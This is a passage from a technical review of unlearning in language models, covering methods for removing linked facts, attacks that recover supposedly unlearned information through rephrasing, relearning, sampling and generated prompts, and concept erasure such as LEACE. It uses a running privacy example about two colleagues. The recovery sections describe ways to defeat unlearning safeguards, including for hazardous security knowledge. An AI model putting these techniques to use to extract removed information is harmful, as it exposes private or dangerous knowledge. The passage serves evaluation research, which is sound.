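Removing only the target fact was easy, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy. But deep unlearning of a single fact in EDU-RELAT can require removing more than ten facts. Wu and colleagues gave the methods the target but not the other facts to remove, and varied the strength of the unlearning, so the supporting facts disappeared only as part of wider damage. These results apply to methods that ignore the links between facts, and a method given the rules might do much better.

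The three better methods generally scored higher on the two Llama models than on two smaller ones, often by about 0.1 in accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, which helps unlearning remove related facts together. Four models are too few to establish this, and gradient ascent did slightly worse on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. All the methods and models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have tested the newer methods described below on other datasets and with other metrics, so those results do not show whether any would pass on EDU-RELAT.

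### Real facts with uncertain links

Real facts often support a conclusion without proving it, so Wei and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, had a second, stronger model judge whether a target could still be inferred. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model they chose 200 facts that it knew with confidence from YAGO3-10, a graph of over a million facts based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they tested each target in three steps:

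1. Starting from the subject of the target, they asked the unlearned model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. They then continued from the facts it confirmed, for up to three links.
2. They kept a fact only if the model answered "yes" with enough confidence.
3. They gave the collected facts to a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, with instructions to use no other knowledge. The judge rated how well the facts supported the target, from 0 (no inference possible) to 5 (near certainty).

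They measured confidence by entropy, calculated from the adjusted probabilities of the three answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.57. The limit was 1, the entropy of a model that gives "yes" and one other answer a probability of 50% each.

One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, enough for the fact to count as unlearned. But the model's answers still confirmed that the firm is known for its connection to Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. From these facts the judge could infer the target. Because this inference is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, a test with strict family rules would have missed it.

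The main score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated an ordinary score, for which the judge saw only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. They also checked whether the model's answers about 2,000 neighbouring facts that did not support any target stayed the same. The table shows some of the 40 combinations of model, method and type of training. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other data. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and imitate it on other data.

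| Model | Method | Unlearned from | Parameters trained | Ordinary score | Score with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | NPO | Questions | Small added set | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 | SCRUB | Questions | All | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 | SCRUB | Sentences | Small added set | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | NegGrad+ | Sentences | All | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
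| Qwen 2.5 | SCRUB | Sentences | Small added set | 0.715 | 0.516 | 74.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | SCRUB | Questions | All | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

In most combinations, the score fell by at least 20% when the judge could use the supporting facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. These percentages make the ordinary test look worse than it is, because many methods had hardly removed the target. A fall from 0.181 to 0.010 counts as 94%, although both scores are close to failure. In the twelve combinations where the ordinary score was at least 0.6, the score fell by between 2% and 31%. Only two of those twelve left more than 80% of the neighbouring answers unchanged.

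In the 2% case, the last row of the table, unlearning also changed about 40% of the neighbouring answers. It blocked the inference by removing much of the surrounding knowledge. A general knowledge test would not have revealed this kind of damage. When SCRUB changed more than 85% of the neighbouring answers in Llama 3, the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, rose from 0.633 to 0.638.

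Some of this forgetting may only be a change in how the models answer. In half of the combinations, Wei and colleagues trained the models on the same kind of yes-or-no question that they later used in the test. A model could do well by learning to stop answering "yes", which would make the target, the supporting facts and the neighbours all appear forgotten. Wei and colleagues give abrupt changes in behaviour as a likely reason this training did so much local damage. The models trained on ordinary sentences kept more of their neighbouring knowledge but usually forgot less of what they were meant to forget.

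To check the judge, they compared its ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets, after deleting random parts of the evidence. They report a strong correlation but show only a scatter plot, with no coefficient. The judge tended to give higher ratings than the students when there were 50 to 100 facts to read, because the students overlooked some of the connections. It sometimes gave lower ratings because it missed a step in a chain. A separate check of 50 responses found no use of outside knowledge, but this check could cover only the reasoning that the judge wrote down, and the judge almost certainly learned many of these facts from Wikipedia during training.

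When Wei and colleagues raised the confidence limit to keep only facts that the model held very firmly, unlearning looked more effective, so the less certain facts had been helping the judge. For someone like Dana, this means that facts a model only half remembers can still matter. The result does not show that weak clues matter in the same way, since a model can be certain that Dana and Lee took the same week off even though that fact is little evidence about their relationship.

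### Methods that act on more than the stated fact

These failures led researchers to extend unlearning beyond the exact text of a request. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes knowledge related to the target as well as the target itself. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" more broadly than Wu and colleagues do, to cover both failing to erase connected knowledge and losing unrelated knowledge. A method that extends unlearning to connected knowledge can easily fix the first problem but cause the second.

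Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, try to suppress every way of expressing an answer. If a model has forgotten that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, they want it to fail on four related kinds of question: a rephrased question, one that uses Charles's full name, the reverse question about William's father, and one such as "When is the birthday of Charles's son?" The paper's first version compares 13 combinations of existing methods, and the July 2026 version compares 15. All had trouble suppressing the answers to such questions.

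Their own method, PerMU, starts by making the model fail. It finds the words in a question to which the model is most sensitive, usually the name of the subject, and adds random noise to the numbers that represent them. In their example, a model asked which sport Lionel Messi plays gives "soccer" a probability of 83% and "football" 12%. After the noise, the most likely next word is "the", at 57%, and "soccer" is far down the list. Let $x$ be the original question and $x'$ the noisy one. PerMU trains the model towards

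$$p(y \mid x') - C\, p(y \mid x),$$

with $C = 0.1$. The first term is what the model says when it cannot recognise the subject. The second pushes down whatever it used to say, including synonyms that nobody listed. This gives PerMU an advantage over a method that lowers the probability of one fixed answer.

Wang and colleagues report a 50.4% improvement in forgetting target data and a 40.7% improvement in forgetting implicit knowledge. Both figures come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and the second is based on rephrased questions, which test the same fact in other words. On those questions, the average probability per token of the correct answer fell to 31.6%, compared with 53.4% for the best competing method and 12.3% for a retrained model. The method is clearly better at suppressing a fact under different wordings, but these figures don't measure whether a model can still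 infer the fact from related ones.

Another dataset, ZsRE, tests the other three kinds of question. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Question | Retrained model | Instruction to act as if the subject were unknown | Best other rival | PerMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation reversed | 50.4 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 74.0 |
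| Subject under another name | 50.4 | 64.8 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| One further step of reasoning | 49.1 | 81.7 | 91.2 | 85.6 |

PerMU helped most with reversed questions. On the other two kinds, instructing the unaltered model to act as if it had never known the subject worked better, though the model then scored lower on general usefulness. Every method remained far from the retrained model on questions that needed another step of reasoning.

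Wang and colleagues repeated this last test on a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of thought. PerMU reduced the overlap to 56.2 on the original questions but only to 73.8 on questions that needed another step, where other methods reduced it to between 72.3 and 76.3. The gap between the two kinds of question was smaller than on an older Llama model, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps a model unlearn. But the reasoning model also lost more of its general usefulness, so the smaller gap may just reflect greater damage to the model.

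PerMU had the highest overall usefulness score in the main TOFU test, but its answers about the authors it was meant to remember got worse. Their overlap with the correct answers was 82.8, compared with 91.6 for the retrained model. The unlearned model also made up answers. When asked about an author known for French literature, it named erotica in response to one wording of the question and mythology in response to another. That author is fictitious, so the false answers do no harm, but a model that assigned Dana a random partner would create a new problem for her.

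Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, try to remove everything a model knows about a person or event. They get the forget set from the model itself, so they do not need the training documents. They prompt the model for triples about the target, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), and keep those that the original model rates as valid. They then turn these triples into sentences and apply gradient ascent or NPO to the part after the target's name. They repeat these steps so that facts missed in one round can come up in a later one. They also unlearn longer descriptions of the target that the original model generated before the process began.

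With the triples alone, Mistral 7B still named the target in 80% of the descriptions where the name was hidden. With the longer descriptions alone, it never named the target, but it could name other people in only 17% of their descriptions. With both, it forgot the target completely and still named other people in 70% of cases. It also retained 84% of the tested facts about other people, compared with 12% after gradient ascent on Wikipedia text about the target.

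This is a large improvement in selectivity, but 16% of the facts about other people is a lot to lose when the aim is to forget one person. On Llama 3.1 8B the loss was 30%. Yamashita and colleagues also chose the best number of training rounds separately for each target, which would be harder without test questions about what should remain.

The triples covered only 38% of the target's known facts in Mistral, but all the tested facts disappeared, so the effect must have spread from the listed facts to others about the same person. When Yamashita and colleagues supplied a list of relation types to ask about, coverage rose to 88% and the model kept 89% of the facts about other people. A fuller list seems to make unlearning more precise, perhaps because weaker unlearning is then enough to remove the facts not on the list.

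This method could start from the name "Dana" alone, which helps when no document states the secret. But it defines a concept as the set of triples that contain the target's name, so it would also remove facts about her projects, job and leave dates. It does not cover facts that need more than one triple, or skills such as carrying out a procedure, which Yamashita and colleagues leave to later work.

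### Protecting the facts around a target

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, take the opposite approach and protect what surrounds the target. Their method, NEDS, applies NPO to the target fact and at the same time trains the model on ten related facts, which they call anchors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n\big[-\log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\big].$$

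Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is the NPO loss on the target, apart from a constant factor. Each $(x_n,y_n)$ is an anchor's question and answer, $w_n$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the anchors are protected. The second term raises the loss if the model forgets an anchor. The method selects anchors from the part of a knowledge graph around the target.

The benchmark, also called GONE, takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday associations. The training uses only direct questions. The test adds rephrased questions, reversed questions and questions that link two or three facts, such as asking for the home country of a film's director. In the table, a forgetting score of 1 means the answers share no words with the correct ones, and the last column gives the word overlap for facts the model should keep. All results are for Wikidata questions.

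| Model | State | Direct | Reversed | Several links | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B | After NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B | After NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B | Before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B | After NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
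| Mistral 7B | After NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Llama 3 forgot far more with NEDS than with NPO, and its overlap on the facts to keep fell only slightly from the original level. Reversed questions remained the weak point. On Mistral, NEDS did worse on them than NPO and moved only about a third of the way from the original score to complete forgetting. Mistral's near-perfect score on questions with several links is less impressive than it looks, because the original model already scored 0.582 on them.

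After unlearning, several models scored higher than before on the facts they were supposed to keep, so the score must reflect something besides preservation. The overlap score gives credit for every correct word in an answer, so a change in the length or form of the answers could raise it. A forgetting score of exactly 1 is also ambiguous, because a model that produced gibberish would also get it.

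Besides checking Llama 3's answers after NEDS, Dahal and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to forgotten answers and to answers it should keep. In a random pair of direct questions, one of each kind, the forgotten answer has the lower probability only 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NEDS still did better than the competing methods on this measure. Some answers are naturally less probable than others, so the figure does not prove that the model retains the facts, but it fits suppression better than removal.

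When a secret follows from other facts, the anchors are the main difficulty, because they come from the target's immediate surroundings, where the supporting facts are also likely to be. In Dana's case, they might well include the leave dates and the hotel booking. NEDS would then train the model to remember the evidence while suppressing the conclusion. The questions with several links might not expose this, because they ask the model to combine the facts and give the final answer. Someone who asked for each fact separately could still combine them, as the judge did for Wei and colleagues.

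The benchmark also avoids the conflict in choosing which facts a model should preserve. Dahal and colleagues accept such a fact only if its answer is more than three links away from the forgotten answer and it belongs to an unrelated type of relation. For example, a model that must forget Einstein's Nobel Prize should still know that he came from Germany. This rule is a sensible way to check for needless damage, but it excludes facts that support the inference, and Dana's company needs to keep those facts.

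NEDS and the method of Yamashita and colleagues also aim to make the model fail completely on the target, but retraining does not produce complete failure. In the ZsRE test, the retrained model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones by about 50 points. A model that has never read about a particular French politician can guess that the politician speaks French.

### How densely the facts connect

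Real data are poorly suited to measuring how the difficulty of unlearning grows with the number of connections. Famous people have more connections but also appear in more documents, and either could make them harder to forget. Qiu and colleagues therefore created PISTOL in 2024, a benchmark that trains models on facts from artificial knowledge graphs. According to Dahal and colleagues, it varies the density of these graphs to study how connections affect unlearning. Because the facts are invented, researchers can add connections without also making anyone more famous.

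EDU-RELAT offers a partial comparison within one dataset. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the family facts' similarity to the targets, which were also family facts. The rules also connect family facts only to one another, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of logical connection from that of similar wording.

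Everyday associations proved harder to remove than encyclopedic facts in the tests on GONE. Gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect on ConceptNet relations, such as what an object is used for. Telling the model to forget worked on direct questions, but the model then also failed on much that it should have kept. Dahal and colleagues suggest that commonsense knowledge is more deeply embedded in a model's parameters. That would matter for Dana and Lee because several of their clues depend on common sense, such as knowing that people who share a home also share a plumber. However, these relations often have several correct answers, so a low forgetting score may partly reflect how hard they are to test.

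### Short chains and scattered clues

The tests above use short chains of named relations. The rules that Wu and colleagues print for deriving a child need only one or two facts, and the chains in Wei and colleagues' test and in GONE have at most three links. Breaking one link is enough to stop such a chain, but the inference about Dana and Lee doesn't depend on any single thread.

The procedure of Wei and colleagues would suit this case best, because the judge receives all the collected facts together and can give weak evidence an intermediate rating. A company could try it with a graph of its own messages in place of YAGO. The search would easily find the shared week in June, since Dana and Lee both connect to the same dates. It could find the promotion panel if the graph included a relation such as "withdrew from". The connection to the plumber would be harder to find, because a reader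 needs to know how homes work to link Dana's hot water to Lee's request, and the messages don't supply that knowledge.

Some clues also become less revealing when someone converts them to triples. "Pigeon" is revealing partly because Lee calls nobody else by that name, and the hotel booking because there is no second one. A graph of positive facts can record the nickname and the booking, but not the absence of others. A judge who saw only those triples might give a low rating, although a colleague who had read the messages would be suspicious.

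The largest difference from Dana's case is that the models in these tests already knew the target as a fact. Wu and colleagues taught their models the family relationships directly, and the other tests use facts that the models could state before unlearning. Gradient ascent can usually suppress such a statement with little damage to the model's other knowledge. In Dana's case there may be no statement to suppress, so the company would face only the harder part of the task, which is removing the supporting facts.

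## Attempts to recover unlearned information

A model that no longer states a fact may still hold it, even though suppressing the stated fact looked like the easy part in the tests on linked facts. Researchers check for this with recovery tests, which try to get the unlearned information back out of the model. Some tests only change the questions. Others train the model a little further, a process called relearning, and measure how much of the information returns. If plainly stated facts come back, unlearning methods would fail Dana even if somebody had written "Dana and Lee are a couple" in a message.

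### Changing the questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods work only through the prompt. They did poorly on the standard measure, forget quality, and almost completely failed when the model had to forget twenty authors. The other four (NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU) change the model's parameters. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026) presented the work in November 2026.

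Gupta and colleagues put these four through a harder test, in which the model had to forget two authors, a total of 40 questions and answers. A second language model asked about each fact in eight styles and revised the questions that failed. A third model compared the replies with the correct answers and scored them from 0 to 1, and any reply above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful recoveries |
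|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *TULIP* that forget quality is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test against a retrained model. The test compares how much probability each model assigns to a correct answer relative to wrong ones. A score of 0.999 means the test found almost no difference in these ratios, not that 99.9% of the information is gone. Scores also vary widely between studies. For NPO on a Llama model of the same size, Kim and colleagues report 0.18 with two authors to forget and 0.00 with ten or twenty, while Gupta and colleagues report 0.919, 0.965 and 0.942.

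The recovery rates also have a weakness, because the comparison is with the model before unlearning. The judge would also accept some answers from a model that had never read about the two authors. In Gupta and colleagues' example of a recovered fact, the model says that an invented author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. A person checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real leak.

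Guessing probably does not explain most of the recoveries, though. A fact that could be guessed from an author's name should leak under every method, but facts that leaked under one method often did not leak under another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. The study is therefore good evidence that a high forget quality does not protect a model against persistent questioning, but weaker evidence of how much information the models retained.

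Standard scores miss leaks partly because some of them depend on the wording of the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was asked which language an invented author usually writes in. After unlearning, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but its reply still contained the word "English". Standard measures are not always so misleading. In *BLADE* (2026), rewording the questions left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged.

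Gupta and colleagues found far less leakage in other languages. They translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without a special strategy. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and 5% in Spanish, but zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This result is hard to compare with the English one because a leak here meant sufficient word overlap with a reference answer. There is also no figure for the model before unlearning. It had learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to answer in Hindi. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would have shared no words with them.

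*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites several studies that found unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that a multilingual company needs to test only in English.

### Relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined what happens when an unlearned model is trained again. Their main experiments used the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. They compared six unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, NPO or random labels, applied either once or in up to 100 successive requests. They then briefly trained the model on the forget set itself, similar retained data, or unrelated text, using no more data than the forget set contained.

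After a single unlearning request, the models lost only part of their accuracy on the forget set, and relearning usually restored most of what they had lost. After 100 requests in one series, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy from 78.90% to zero. The table shows how much of that accuracy returned.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Similar retained data | Unrelated data |
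|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Much of the recovery in the last column may come from the model regaining the ability to predict text at all, because gradient ascent had also damaged everything else. With a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retained data fell from 65.5% to 6.2% and then returned to 65.0%. That would weaken what looks like the best evidence that the information was never removed, which is that the model recovered after training on unrelated text that cannot teach it what was in a particular abstract. A model that had never seen these abstracts would still predict many of their words correctly, but Xu, Yue and colleagues compare their results with the original model, not with a retrained one.

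*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same relearning budget and tests it on retained and general knowledge as well as the forgotten material. If accuracy rises only on the forgotten material, the recovery is specific to that material. If accuracy rises on all the questions, the further training has probably repaired general damage.

Milder attempts on the collapsed Yi model, such as rewording questions, adding examples to the prompt and storing the parameters at lower precision, all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. This is consistent with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose models still worked normally and could respond to a better question. But the Yi result means that a model can pass every test based on questions and still fail as soon as somebody trains it further.

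Relearning did not always restore the unlearned information. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent at ten times the learning rate of the mildest setting, accuracy fell to zero on both the forget set and the retained data. Relearning on the forget set raised these accuracies to only 2.1% and 1.8%, respectively, so the model had lost nearly everything else along with the target information.

A method that changes only the most influential parameters was more resistant to recovery. In one run, it reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retained data also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Xu, Yue and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is justified because these trials attempted recovery with only retained or unrelated data, whereas in their main experiments a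 tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* offers an explanation for why relearning is fast. If unlearning breaks only the connection between a question and its answer, the structure behind the answer stays in the parameters. Further training then only has to repair that connection, which takes far fewer steps than learning the material from scratch.

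### The objection that the tests teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery tests reteach the model the information it was supposed to have unlearned. If so, the information that appears afterwards may have come from the test rather than from what the model retained.

Relearning tests can overstate how much unlearned knowledge a model recovers. Researchers demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors and tested it on questions about others. The invented authors are unrelated, so the training should not have helped, but accuracy on the new questions rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right answer. A relearning test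 on the same questions would have counted this improvement as recovered knowledge, even though Phi-1.5 had never had that knowledge.

Xu, Yue and colleagues' own results show a sign of the same effect. After some unlearning runs, relearning on the forget set raised accuracy to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have helped the model organise its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the model on the same material again.

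A prompt can also carry answers. Feng and colleagues consider a test that places an automatically generated string of 100 tokens before every question. With this string, an unlearned model answered about 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions correctly. They estimate the information needed to specify that many answers as

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits},$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

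$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore contain the answers. To show that this can affect results, Feng and colleagues generated a string using a model that had memorised the questions. That string raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This calculation shows only how much information the string could hold. A string can contain only what was available to the program that generated it. If the program had only a few questions and the unlearned model, any further answers in the string must have come from that model, so the unlearning has failed. The objection holds when the program can also use the original model, as it could in the test that Feng and colleagues criticise.

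Feng and colleagues also criticize the form of the answers. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by giving a letter or by assigning the text of one option a higher probability than the rest. With the generated string, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose letters but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Relearning also restored accuracy more fully for letters than for text, especially after NPO. They recommend that researchers report several answer formats and limit how much information a test may supply.

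If a model reliably picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test, and the test itself doesn't give the answer away, the model still has the information, even if it scores poorly in another format. Differences between formats are therefore a reason to doubt claims of successful forgetting at least as much as claims of recovery.

### Findings that survive the objection

Some tests try to recover unlearned information without training the model further. *Leak@k* tests models on three widely used benchmarks. The models seemed to have forgotten the sensitive information when they always gave their most probable answer. Chatbots usually choose among probable words at random, and when the researchers sampled several answers this way, the information reliably reappeared. Asking the same question repeatedly adds no new information, so re-teaching cannot explain the leaks, although more attempts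 also raise the chance of a lucky guess.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 without any retraining. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers tested 23 models meant to have forgotten dangerous knowledge about computer security. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

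Relearning tests can also avoid the objection if the facts used for training reveal nothing about the facts used for testing. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that one of their datasets paired random names with random years of birth. Learning one invented person's birth year cannot help a model work out another's, so the shared patterns that Feng and colleagues found can hardly explain a recovery. No technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information. 新智元 reports that retraining restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning.

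*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* also checked whether the test could detect facts known to be hidden. The researchers trained a model on the birth years by changing one group of its layers, then applied gradient ascent only to other layers. The facts must still have been in the untouched layers, and the test found them. According to a later note in the paper, this conclusion held after the results were revised.

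Another good control is to put a retrained model, which has never seen the forgotten material, through the same relearning. If relearning only taught the material again, the retrained model should learn it just as fast. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which used TOFU, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the forgotten answers rapidly, while the retrained model learned them more slowly. The comparison is not quite fair because it measures each model's gain from its own starting point, and a model that unlearning has pushed below the level of a sensible guess has more to gain.

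Together, these results make it very likely that common methods leave much of the information in place. How much remains is less certain, and some of the highest recovery figures probably include guesses or newly taught answers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes current unlearning methods as failing after just a few steps of hostile training.

Some unlearning methods are exceptions and resist recovery. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a method after which the model recovered little beyond the facts an attacker supplied, while accuracy under a rival method, built to resist relearning, rose back to 58%. Such results also matter for the validity of the tests, since a test that every method failed would do little to distinguish removal from suppression.

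### Testing for a conclusion that nobody wrote down

All these tests require a known answer. The judge in Gupta and colleagues' study compared each reply with a reference, and Deeb and Roger knew every invented person's birth year. The company knows what to look for about Dana and Lee only because Dana told it. It could ask the unlearned model about the two in many ways, then ask the same questions about other pairs of colleagues. If the model's answers suggested a relationship between Dana and Lee more often than between the other pairs, the unlearning would have failed.

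Relearning would be much harder to interpret. Suppose the company trains the model further on ordinary office messages, including some of the six threads, and the model then names the relationship. The model may have retained the conclusion in its parameters, or it may have inferred it anew from the messages. Deeb and Roger could rule out the second explanation because their training facts were unrelated to their test facts, but the facts that remain after unlearning an inferred target are, by definition, related to it. Training on unrelated text would avoid the problem but would be a weaker test. A retrained model could serve as a control, but only once the company had chosen a forget set.

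The problem is harder for couples who have told nobody. To make sure that its model revealed no secret relationships among 200 employees, the company would have to query it about all 19,900 possible pairs. Even if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of them, the company would have a list of about 199 supposed couples. It could not tell which were real without asking the people concerned, and the list itself would seriously invade their privacy.

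## Evidence from inside the model

Recovery tests measure what someone can extract from a model, so in the case of Dana and Lee they could not show whether the model had kept a conclusion or had just worked it out. Looking inside the model might show which it was. Researchers can inspect its parameters, which stay fixed after training, and its representations, which it computes anew for each text. If a concept had a definite place in either, an engineer could remove it there and check that it was gone.

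### Removing a concept from representations

The strongest positive result concerns representations. The method in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) starts with representations labelled for a concept, such as those of biographies marked as describing a woman or a man. It changes the representations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total.

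Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) losses, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0].$$

The two groups must have the same average representation, because otherwise some linear classifier can exploit the difference. When the averages match, every linear score also has the same average in both groups, and variation around that average can only add to the loss.

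Their two-dimensional example has four equally common points:

| Original point | Concept | After deleting the second number | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | Absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The averages are (0, 1) with the concept and (0, −1) without it, so only the second number reveals the concept. Deleting that number makes the averages equal, with an average squared change of 2. But the second number is always the first plus or minus 1, so LEACE replaces it with the first. This erases the concept just as well and halves the average squared change to 1.

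LEACE rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction. After Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict the person's gender no better than by guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the same representations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

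They also applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the method had removed something the model relies on. Belrose and colleagues would like to see tests on much narrower concepts, and a relationship between two particular people is about as narrow as a concept can be.

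### What equal averages leave behind

Two groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose a representation has one number for each of two colleagues, which is 1 if that colleague takes the first week of June off and −1 if they take the second. If couples always take the same week and other pairs never do, couples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other pairs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers still gives 1 for every couple and −1 for every other pair.

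Neural networks are not linear, so later layers of the same model could use such a trace. LEACE would work if an earlier layer had already computed "same week" as a separate number, but nothing guarantees that. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a similar case where a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can defend against every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

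Newer methods still try to remove a concept's non-linear traces. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove these traces gradually and measure how much useful information is lost as they do so. More capable models, whose representations separate concepts better, lost less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier non-linear methods as limited and derives stronger ones by making the edited representation independent of the concept.

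A different problem arises when the concept to be removed is associated with something the model should keep. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies representations of chest X-rays that hospitals share so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The representations also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which the hospitals may want to hide. Chest tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung.

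Let $W$ be the diagnosis and $Z$ the chest tube. Suppose an eraser removes every average difference due to the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average representations with and without a collapsed lung. Across all patients, the difference between those with and without a tube is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0] = \beta\,(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

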